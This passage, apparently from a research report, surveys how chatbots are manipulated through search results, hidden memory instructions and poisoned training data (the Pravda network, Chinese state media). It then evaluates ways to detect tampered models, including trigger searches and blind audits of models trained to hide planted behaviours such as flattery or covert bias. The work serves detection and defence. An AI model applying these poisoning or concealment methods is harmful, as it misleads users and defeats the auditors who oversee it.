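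Nobody else had written about the reporter's hot-dog eating or the imaginary tracker, so a search could find only the planted pages. The tests show how easily a new claim about an obscure subject can get into a chatbot's answers, but they don't show that one web page could change what it says about the capital of France.

Companies have a reason to try the same thing with their products. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of getting AI systems to retrieve, cite or summarise particular content. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that do this work and cites a projection that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. Much of the work is ordinary marketing, and a page written to be easy for a chatbot to find isn't necessarily false.

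Some manipulation targets memory, the notes that some assistants keep between conversations, rather than training or search. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to influence assistants' recommendations this way. Their buttons for summarising a page carried hidden instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Switching search off would not remove such a slant, so a tester should use a new account with an empty memory.

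### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots on political subjects is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites also known as Portal Kombat. It has about 180 domains and subdomains in many languages and very few human readers, according to Re: Russia. Estimates of its output differ. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, cites a figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024, or about 9,800 a day. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, put the 2024 figure at about 6,000 a day and later counted up to 23,000 a day.

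The network became famous in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, and wrote that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. But Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the same result as an effect of training, as did much of the later discussion.

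Both routes are possible in principle. The American Sunlight Project, which calls the training route "LLM grooming", argues that the network only has to wait for crawlers to collect its pages, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Even if a developer blocked all of the network's domains, its claims could still reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources.

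Coverage of the network often cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a model, but that attack made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger, rather than repeat a factual claim.

Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in April 2025 and got much lower figures than NewsGuard. They put 13 questions to four copies of each chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used such a link to support the false claim. Most of the other answers with Pravda links warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, though about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

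The links were concentrated in answers to obscure questions. The table is based on the group's counts, with 32 answers per question.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

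The group concludes that the links reflect data voids (subjects on which reliable sources have published little) rather than grooming. The data supports the existence of these voids, but it is much less clear that the data counts against manipulation. The group expected successful grooming to produce links for all kinds of questions, whereas someone trying to influence a chatbot would do well to choose subjects that nobody else covers.

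The links also provide little evidence about training. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. At least 17 of the 21 answers did not rely on a Pravda link, so their false claims could have come from other web pages, training or the questions themselves.

The German broadcaster NDR ran 30 queries and also found few citations of the network, which appeared in the answers to 2 of them. That rate is close to the 8% in the British and Swiss test, but with only 30 queries the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

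### Tests of sanctioned and state-aligned sources

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), a Euronews article from July 2026, describes a study by the British think tank Demos. The researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

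Demos asked five models about these claims in English, German and French. In 16.6% of the 3,000 responses, the model endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and in 52% it rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, says that this kind of manipulation works through live web search and does not change the model, so the study is evidence about retrieval. The companies also objected to the choice of models. OpenAI told Euronews that the tested model had been retired and was available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished its raw model from its finished assistant, which has extra safeguards. The percentages may not apply to the products most people use.

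FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, examined which sources three models cite on global conflicts. State-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of responses, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). But FDD counts Al Jazeera, which belongs to a network controlled by the Qatari state, as state-aligned, and did the study because Al Jazeera appeared so often in answers about Ukraine. Citing Al Jazeera is very different from making a claim about soldiers' bodies.

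### Why the rates differ

| Test | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| NDR | Cited the Pravda network | 2 of 30 |
| Demos | Endorsed a sanctioned outlet's material or gave it legitimacy | 16.6% |
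| FDD | Contained state-aligned propaganda, broadly defined | 57% |

Scoring explains some of these differences. If Demos had also counted answers that failed to mention the sanctioned source, its figure would have been 47.5%. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it, and of not publishing its full questions or scoring rules.

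The choice of claims to test matters at least as much. In the Alyukov study, the share of answers with a Pravda link ranged from zero for questions about famous falsehoods to 12.5% for more obscure ones.

The wording of the question also affects the result. In its regular audits, NewsGuard asks about each claim neutrally and in other ways, including with leading questions that assume the claim is true (TechBriefly, 2025). In a study by ISD, ChatGPT provided three times as many Russian sources for biased or malicious questions as for neutral ones, according to Newswav's *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked two chatbots about the causes of the war in Ukraine and got mainstream explanations with links to outlets such as Reuters. The Kremlin's arguments appeared, in quotation marks, only after the writer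 asked for Russian sources.

Leading questions still belong in an audit because people do ask them, but an audit made up mostly of such questions measures how a chatbot responds to someone who already half believes the story. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the Demos study shows only that a chatbot will play along with leading questions about one time in six. That fairly describes the 16.6% figure, but playing along with a story about soldiers' bodies is still a serious failure.

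In an extreme case, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) directly asked chatbots for material from sanctioned Russian media. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided it, while Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*. Meta AI's refusal shows that a developer can block such sources, but the test did not measure how often they appear when nobody asks for them.

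### Whether chatbots are getting worse

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news generally, not only those from the Pravda network. Chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The rate was just over 28% in January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the audit with 11 chatbots in May 2026, but its public announcement gives no overall rate.

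Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that, between the two August audits, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline a question. These changes let chatbots retrieve false pages and gave them more chances to repeat falsehoods, so the rise to 35% is probably not a sign of poisoned training data. The changes also made the chatbots more useful for other questions.

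Each audit is also small, with ten claims asked in three ways, or 30 answers per chatbot. The 10% that The Decoder reports for Claude in August 2025 is therefore three answers, and Gemini's 16.67% is five. NewsGuard picks claims that are in the news at the time, so the fall from 35% to 28% could mean that chatbots improved or that the January claims were easier to recognise.

Web traffic gives a rough idea of ordinary use, which none of these audits measures. From October to December 2025, AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sites under EU sanctions, according to 24tv.ua's *Самые популярные чат-боты пиарят сайты с российской пропагандой*. ChatGPT alone sent more than 88,000 visits to RT, but this was tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of views RT got from other sources. Chatbots mattered more to small sites, and Claude accounted for almost 10%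 of the referrals to News Pravda. These figures leave out people who read an answer without following a link, but they also include people who had asked for a Russian source.

### How much state media is in training data

The best evidence for the training route comes from research on state media, much of which its publishers wrote for human readers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state-owned or state-funded news outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. (Many are repeats from successive crawls, and about 58 million are distinct.)

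They divided the outlets into those whose governments control what they publish and independent ones such as the BBC. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the two shares gives

2013: 0.39 × 0.36% ≈ 0.14% of all English pages

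2025: 0.93 × 0.19% ≈ 0.18% of all English pages

The share of controlled outlets in the whole English dataset therefore hardly changed. The recent jump to 93% happened mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. English-language models are losing independent reporting, which would otherwise compete with the controlled outlets on the same subjects.

The classification is also debatable because Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels classify Voice of America and other outlets funded by the US government as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

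State media makes up far more of the text in some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from government-controlled outlets. It also supplies 7.0% of pages in Hausa, a West African language, but nearly all of those come from outlets that the group counts as independent.

Counting pages by website misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for copied wording instead. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long passages with these articles.

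More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of about 189 million. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. These shares probably matter more for the effect on a model than the overall 1.64%, because the effect of a planted claim depends mainly on how much other text there is on the same subject.

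Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which is also the share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues attributed to state media by website. The two groups used different datasets and lists of outlets, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that counting by website finds only a fraction of the text that state media produces.

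The developers of TildeOpen removed Russian state propaganda from their training data and believe they were the first to do so. In *TildeOpen LLM*, they point to the domains that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. If Russian state media spreads to other sites as Chinese state media does, blocking domains would leave most of the copies in the training data.

### What state media does to a model

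AI companies keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They chose 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media articles, gave models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models had therefore probably been trained on this wording, though perhaps from copies rather than the original sites.

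To measure its effect, the group continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and other web text. After each run, they gave the model ordinary post-training in English. They then asked it 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and compared its answers with the original model's.

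After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. That number of articles is within the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a false claim. The two other kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. The unscripted news covered the same events, so the difference probably comes from the government's wording and emphasis rather than from the events themselves.

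The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country, while a model trained on the same number of other web pages still described it as autocratic. Most differences may have been much smaller, because the 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

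Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment, so it had little competing material on Chinese politics in that language. A model with more might have been less affected. The group repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but acknowledges that it cannot know how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

### Answers in different languages

A model's answers draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question, so if state media affects commercial models too, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the language of each prompt. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3%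 of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

Larger models showed a bigger difference. With another language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and Claude Opus scored higher than the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese websites.

A weakness of this comparison is that people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even without a government script. Censorship, which is also a form of state control, could have the same effect without propaganda by removing critical text.

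The group therefore compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. They asked about 134 questions per country, in the country's own language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. Comparing with Chinese or Spanish instead of English gave similar results.

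A general tendency to write kindly about one's own country would not explain this pattern, since that tendency should appear in Norway as well as in Turkmenistan. But countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text they put online. Another concern is that GPT-4o rated OpenAI's models and Claude Opus rated Anthropic's.

The pattern also appears in a newer model than those in the original study. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that, in a later audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, answers in the local language again favoured those in power more where the media was less open.

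Waight and colleagues accept that no part of this research proves that state media caused the slant in a commercial model, but together the results make it the most convincing case of an effect through training. The evidence is of slant more than of false facts, because the tests measured which answer was more favourable to a government, and a favourable answer can be accurate. It may not be data poisoning either, since the group believes that the influence has so far been unintentional.

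State media can also affect answers through retrieval. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media as sources on territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. The same narrative may therefore be in both a chatbot's training data and the sources it retrieves through search. An outside tester could separate the two effects only by switching search off.

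### Closed training data and unproven intent

Even with search off, an outsider can rarely trace a false answer to its source. If a chatbot repeats a claim that appeared on a Pravda site, the model might have learned it there, from the Russian outlet that published it first, from a Wikipedia article or from a fact-check that quoted it. Someone with access to the training data, which AI companies do not give outsiders, could look for documents containing the claim and, at considerable cost, retrain the model without them.

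Intent is almost as hard to establish. A site with millions of articles and few readers looks as if someone built it for machines, but it might also exist to impress whoever pays for it. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Leaks and payment records sometimes provide better evidence. In June 2026, Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, they describe a plan for reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape what AI systems later "know" about the war and NATO. The documents are good evidence of intent, but a contractor's plan doesn't show that the effort worked.

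Governments other than Russia's are also under suspicion. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published 100 reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, found that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly $1 million through subcontracts. Columbia Journalism Review warns that such text ends up in training data, where its source is no longer identifiable. That is plausible, but crawlers would first have to collect the 100 reports and filters would have to let them through, as with comments on web pages.

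The companies could answer some of these questions, because they know what their models trained on, which pages their chatbots retrieve and what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on chatbot use, which would at least show how often people ask the kind of obscure question that leads to a Pravda site.

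## Tests of methods for detecting a manipulated model

A company that holds its own training data and weights may fail to notice that someone has tampered with them. To check for tampering, it can run standard benchmarks, question the model, compare the answers with a reference source, search the training data or examine the model's internal numbers. Researchers have measured how well several of these methods work, mostly on models they had altered themselves, often heavily, so an auditor facing a careful attacker may do worse.

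### Benchmark scores and what to compare them with

Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on documents that gave Beijing as the capital of Spain, and a control copy on the same documents with Madrid in place of Beijing. They then tested both copies and the original model on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They ran the test once with only the question in the prompt and once with five worked examples added.

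| Model | Score, question only | Score, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.35% | 72.07% |
| Control trained on "Madrid" | 73.28% | 73.24% |
| Trained on "Beijing" | 72.97% | 72.08% |

On the questions alone, the model trained on the falsehood scored 4.39 points below the original, which might make a developer suspicious. But the control had fallen almost as far. The drop has two parts:

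false − original = (control − original) + (false − control)

−4.39 ≈ −4.07 − 0.31

Further training on any narrow set of documents can make a model forget other things, and this forgetting accounts for the 4.07 points. Only the remaining 0.31 points could come from the false claim, and the margin of error runs from −0.855 to +0.235, so the true difference may be zero.

The result reversed when the test included worked examples. The model trained on the falsehood scored the same as the original, so a developer comparing those two would find nothing wrong. Compared with the control, it scored 1.16 points lower, with a margin of error from −1.65 to −0.66. Tian and Rizoiu ran this version after seeing the first results, so its result is better treated as tentative until it is tested further.

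The margins of error also account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs. When the researchers trained two more pairs with different random seeds, the model trained on the falsehood scored 0.35 points below its control in one pair and 10.45 points above it in the other. The second gap arose because the control did unusually badly, at 61.07%, not because the false data improved the model. A developer with a single control could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the random seed.

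Some of the variation has little to do with knowledge. The original model chose option D for 24.2% of the questions, the first control for 40.6%, and the model trained on the falsehood for 28.8%. On the questions about moral scenarios, the gap between the two trained models ranged from −13.3 to +8.4 points depending on the order of the answers.

Even a perfectly stable benchmark would miss most planted claims because it has too few questions about them. In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body. The model gave this false location in all 12 direct tests. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and only two ask where it is. The model answered both correctly. If it had got both wrong, its score would have fallen by 0.014 points.

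More specialised benchmarks do not necessarily reveal manipulation. Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models matched clean ones on the tests researchers routinely use for medical models. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that a model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks after researchers edited 1.1% of its weights to insert false biomedical facts.

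Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a warning sign in one benchmark. In *ToxScreen*, they compared about 800 models trained with planted behaviours against clean models. The average score on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean models' average, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. They fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to write negatively, so an unexpectedly good score could also be a warning. However, an outside auditor would not have the clean model needed to see the change, and in the *Layer of Truth* experiments a truthfulness test mostly failed to detect the planted errors.

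A developer can compare each new version of a model with the previous one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a statistical test that checks whether the responses of two versions differ by more than chance. To measure false alarms, the researchers compared sets of responses from the same version, repeating the test 24 times on each of ten versions of Llama 3. After 4,000 responses, nine versions had produced no false alarms, and one had produced them in 8% of its tests, or about two of the 24.

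That is a good record, but the test has to measure a particular behaviour, such as toxic language. A false claim about one supplier would hardly affect a score averaged over thousands of answers on other subjects. Legitimate updates also change behaviour, so a developer would still have to work out whether a detected change was harmful.

### Questioning a model about a known subject

An auditor who already suspects a particular claim has a much easier task. In the bushfire study, models trained on misleading posts asserted the arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. If each new question has the same independent chance *p* of producing the claim, then

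chance that *n* questions all miss it = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 15/36, the chance that none of five answers makes the claim is (21/36)⁵, or about 7%. But the 15 answers came from three models that made the claim at very different rates.

| Share of answers that make the claim | Chance that five questions all miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 0.4% | 3 |
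| 5 of 12 (same as 15 of 36) | 6.8% | 6 |
| 2 of 12 | 40.2% | 17 |
| 1 of 100 | 95.1% | 299 |

The first three rows show the three models. An auditor given one of them at random would miss the claim about 16% of the time, more than twice the 7% implied by the pooled figure. The last row is hypothetical, but an attacker might well be satisfied with a claim that appears in one answer in a hundred if millions of people use the model.

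The assumption of independence is also optimistic. The models in this study always chose the most probable next token, so asking the same question five times would have produced the same answer each time. The auditor needs different questions, and if one fails to reveal the manipulation, similar ones may fail too.

Choosing the right kind of question improves detection more than asking more questions. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim in seven of nine answers, so the chance that five such requests would all miss it is about 0.05%. The other requests produced it in eight of 27 answers, so the chance that five of those would all miss it is about 17%.

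The wording of the question and the scoring rule can change a test's result. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama 3.1 8B on false capitals for 12 countries, then asked it for each capital. When they asked for the city alone and accepted only a bare city name, they counted one false answer in 12. When they also accepted full sentences that named the city, they counted six in the same replies. When they asked for one factual sentence, the model gave the false capital 11 times. They added the looser scoring rule after reading the replies, but they found no false capitals when they applied it to the untouched and truthfully trained models.

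An auditor using the first method would have concluded that the model was almost unaffected. Correct answers would not show that the model was unaffected either, because in the card game some facts that passed a direct probe still changed decisions.

### Finding the subject in the first place

An auditor who does not know the subject of the planted claim has to find it before any of these calculations apply. Suppose that the auditor spreads the questions evenly over some of the possible subjects, and that the claim concerns one of them:

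chance of seeing the claim = share of subjects covered × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Here *n* is the number of questions per subject. As an illustration, take 10,000 possible subjects and a budget of 5,000 questions.

| How the auditor spends 5,000 questions | Subjects covered | Chance of seeing the claim, *p* = 5/12 | Chance of seeing the claim, *p* = 2/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions on each of 100 subjects | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
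| 5 questions on each of 1,000 subjects | 10% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 question on each of 5,000 subjects | 50% | 20.8% | 8.3% |

The auditor's chance of finding the claim cannot exceed the share of subjects covered, however thoroughly the auditor examines each one. With fifty questions per subject, the auditor will almost certainly see the claim if its subject is on the list, but 99% of the time it is not. Asking one question per subject works best here, although any single question will probably not reveal the claim.

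The table leaves out the work of checking the broad search's answers. If the model makes ordinary mistakes in 5% of its answers, the 5,000 answers will contain about 250 errors. The planted claim will appear among them 0.2 times on average, and a single appearance looks like any other mistake. The auditor would have to check every answer against a reliable source, then ask further questions about each error to see whether the model repeats it. Even that might not have been enough in the bushfire study, since models trained on corrected posts also repeated some wrong numbers.

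The figure of 10,000 subjects is invented, and it is probably too low because each subject contains many possible claims. An auditor is more likely to find the manipulation by starting with subjects where someone has a motive to mislead and little reliable text exists, such as a small company's safety record or a disputed local election. This helps only if the auditor guesses the attacker's interests correctly.

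### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so Alber and colleagues automated the task for medicine. Their method screens a model's output rather than its training data. GPT-4 first reduces a passage to short statements that link two medical terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of such links, and treats any statement the graph does not support as potentially harmful. The graph in the main experiments contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links, which its makers had extracted by computer from medical research papers.

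The method caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The researchers also report an F1 score of 85.7%. This score combines recall, the share of harmful content that the method catches, with precision, the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a recall of 0.919 and an F1 of 0.857, precision comes to about 0.80, so roughly one alarm in five was false.

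False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in everyday use, where harmful answers should be rarer than in a test. If, for illustration, half of the test passages were harmful, the method must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that gives harmful advice 1% of the time, it would then catch nine of the ten harmful answers but also flag about 224 harmless ones. A hospital might accept this if a second check took little effort, but not if a doctor had to read every flagged answer.

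The method's results depend heavily on which graph it uses. Alber and colleagues also tried a graph based on the Metathesaurus, a large collection of medical vocabularies that the US National Institutes of Health maintains. With that graph, the method recognised only about 11% of true, harmless statements. The graph doesn't even link appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Denials are also difficult because the graphs mostly record positive links. Without a special step, the method could match "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to a link that means the opposite.

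News would be much harder to check this way. Medical facts change slowly enough for someone to compile them, but a graph of current events would have to include yesterday's police statement and distinguish between 24 people charged and 24 people arrested. It would contain little or nothing about the latest events. Screening answers also leaves the falsehood in the weights, where it could still affect a decision without appearing in the answer.

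### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Someone who finds a suspicious answer and has the training data can look for the documents that caused it, most simply by searching for the same wording. Some of Tian and Rizoiu's models gave unusable replies when asked to choose between two options. Tian and Rizoiu searched those replies for runs of at least eight tokens that also appeared in the neutral background text they had used for training.

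| Model | Unusable replies | Replies containing a copied run of background text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama trained on false capitals | 648 | 492 |
| Llama trained on true capitals | 768 | 768 |
| Gemma trained on true capitals | 271 | 271 |

The search traced the fault to training, which had repeated a small set of background passages so often that the models recited them instead of answering.

The method works far less well when a model puts a claim in its own words. One false briefing in the bushfire study reported 13 arson arrests, a number that none of the misleading posts contained. A search for the briefing's exact wording would not have found the posts. A looser search for documents that mention both arrests and arson would have found them, but in a web-sized collection it would also have returned a great many accurate reports of other fires.

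Finding a matching document does not prove that the document caused the answer. Retraining the model without the suspected documents would be a stronger test, but it would cost too much to do routinely for a large commercial model.

Provenance records, which list where each document came from, would make the search easier. A developer who discovers that a website has been publishing false reports could use them to find everything from that site, see which models trained on it, and leave it out next time. But the records don't show whether a document is true. They also don't trace copies back to their source, such as the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found mostly outside known government and news sites.

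Tracing and provenance records would reveal little if no single document contains anything false or objectionable, as in the experiments with old bird names and with number sequences from an altered teacher model.

### Searching for triggers in the weights

An auditor who examines an open model, or one whose training data the attacker has deleted, has only the weights. Hughes and colleagues designed their roughly 800 models to test what such an auditor can do. They assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but does not know the trigger or whether anyone has altered the model, and has no clean copy for comparison. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In most of them, poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

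The simplest method worked best. The group took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Part of the shortfall comes from attacks that had failed to implant the behaviour.

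These results overstate how easily an auditor would find a trigger, because the list of candidates always included the trigger and the group inserted the candidates where it had appeared in training. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including a given token. A well-funded laboratory could test every token, although even the shorter list requires about 3.6 million responses per model. Two-token triggers would be much harder to find, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

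Three other, more sophisticated methods, which adjust a string of tokens step by step to provoke the behaviour, never found the planted trigger. They found different strings that make the model misbehave, often called jailbreaks, which also exist in many models that nobody has poisoned.

Jailbreaks are also the main source of false alarms. Hughes and colleagues give no overall rate, but some of their individual cases are bad:

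- In one Qwen3-4B model, trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random candidates produced the wrong label, so the real trigger's first place meant nothing.
- In a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to answer harmful requests, the typical random candidate succeeded 53% of the time.
- In a Qwen3-4B model with the same planted behaviour, the real trigger ranked only 345th.

The group argues that a model this easy to provoke is suspicious even if the auditor never identifies the trigger. Such behavior is a fair reason not to deploy the model, but it is poor evidence of poisoning, since careless fine-tuning could have a similar effect.

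To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how closely the unwanted behaviour is tied to the model's weights. They calculated how sensitive a behaviour such as refusing is to small changes in the prompt and the weights together, with and without a candidate string, and divided the first value by the second. A low ratio suggests that the string makes the model bypass its normal mechanism. Most jailbreaks had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had a lower one. This looks promising, but the researchers do not report how many candidates fell on each side of the cut-off, and their paper gives it as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another.

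Only one of the four planted behaviours resembles trigger-free poisoning. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special phrase in the prompt. Depending on the model, between 55% and 100% of answers that discussed him were negative, compared with at most 3% on prompts that did not concern him. They call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target has no reason to test that name. A false claim would be even harder to find, because software can rate an answer's hostility from the wording alone but needs the correct facts to identify a false statement.

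Other methods of inspecting a model's internals have similar gaps. The linear probes that Slocum and colleagues trained missed all the planted claims about recent events, and patching requires a clean copy of the model. Hughes and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that extracts poisoned training examples from the weights. It assumes the attacker used one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, which an attacker planting a false news story would have no reason to do.

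### Audits in which the auditor does not know the answer

The tests closest to a real investigation are blind exercises, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and an auditor tries to identify it without being told what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such exercises on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. The researchers also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked.

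The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most versions of the test, use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
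|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
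| Adjusting the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools outperformed chat only when a second model supplied many different prompts. This fits the calculation about unknown subjects, in which checking more subjects mattered more than examining each one closely.

The most successful audits did not require the model's weights, but they did require sending text outside the usual chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An outside auditor would therefore depend on the company for this access or have to work with an open model. Tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on average they made little difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

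Detection depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from 40,000 documents that described it, much like the documents other groups have used to implant false claims. With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 82.6 to 86.6% of audits of these models. The tools helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against disclosure. A false claim learned from documents may therefore be easier to uncover than a slant learned from example conversations. But 40,000 documents on one subject leave an unusually strong mark, and text scattered across the web might not.

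The success rates are hard to apply to false facts for other reasons too. A false claim about a supplier appears only when the supplier comes up, whereas flattery shows up in almost any conversation. The agent also knew that every model in the exercise had a planted behaviour, while a real auditor would have to recognise when there is nothing to find. Because the agent always submitted ten guesses, the exercise does not show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger agent or an experienced team might do considerably better.

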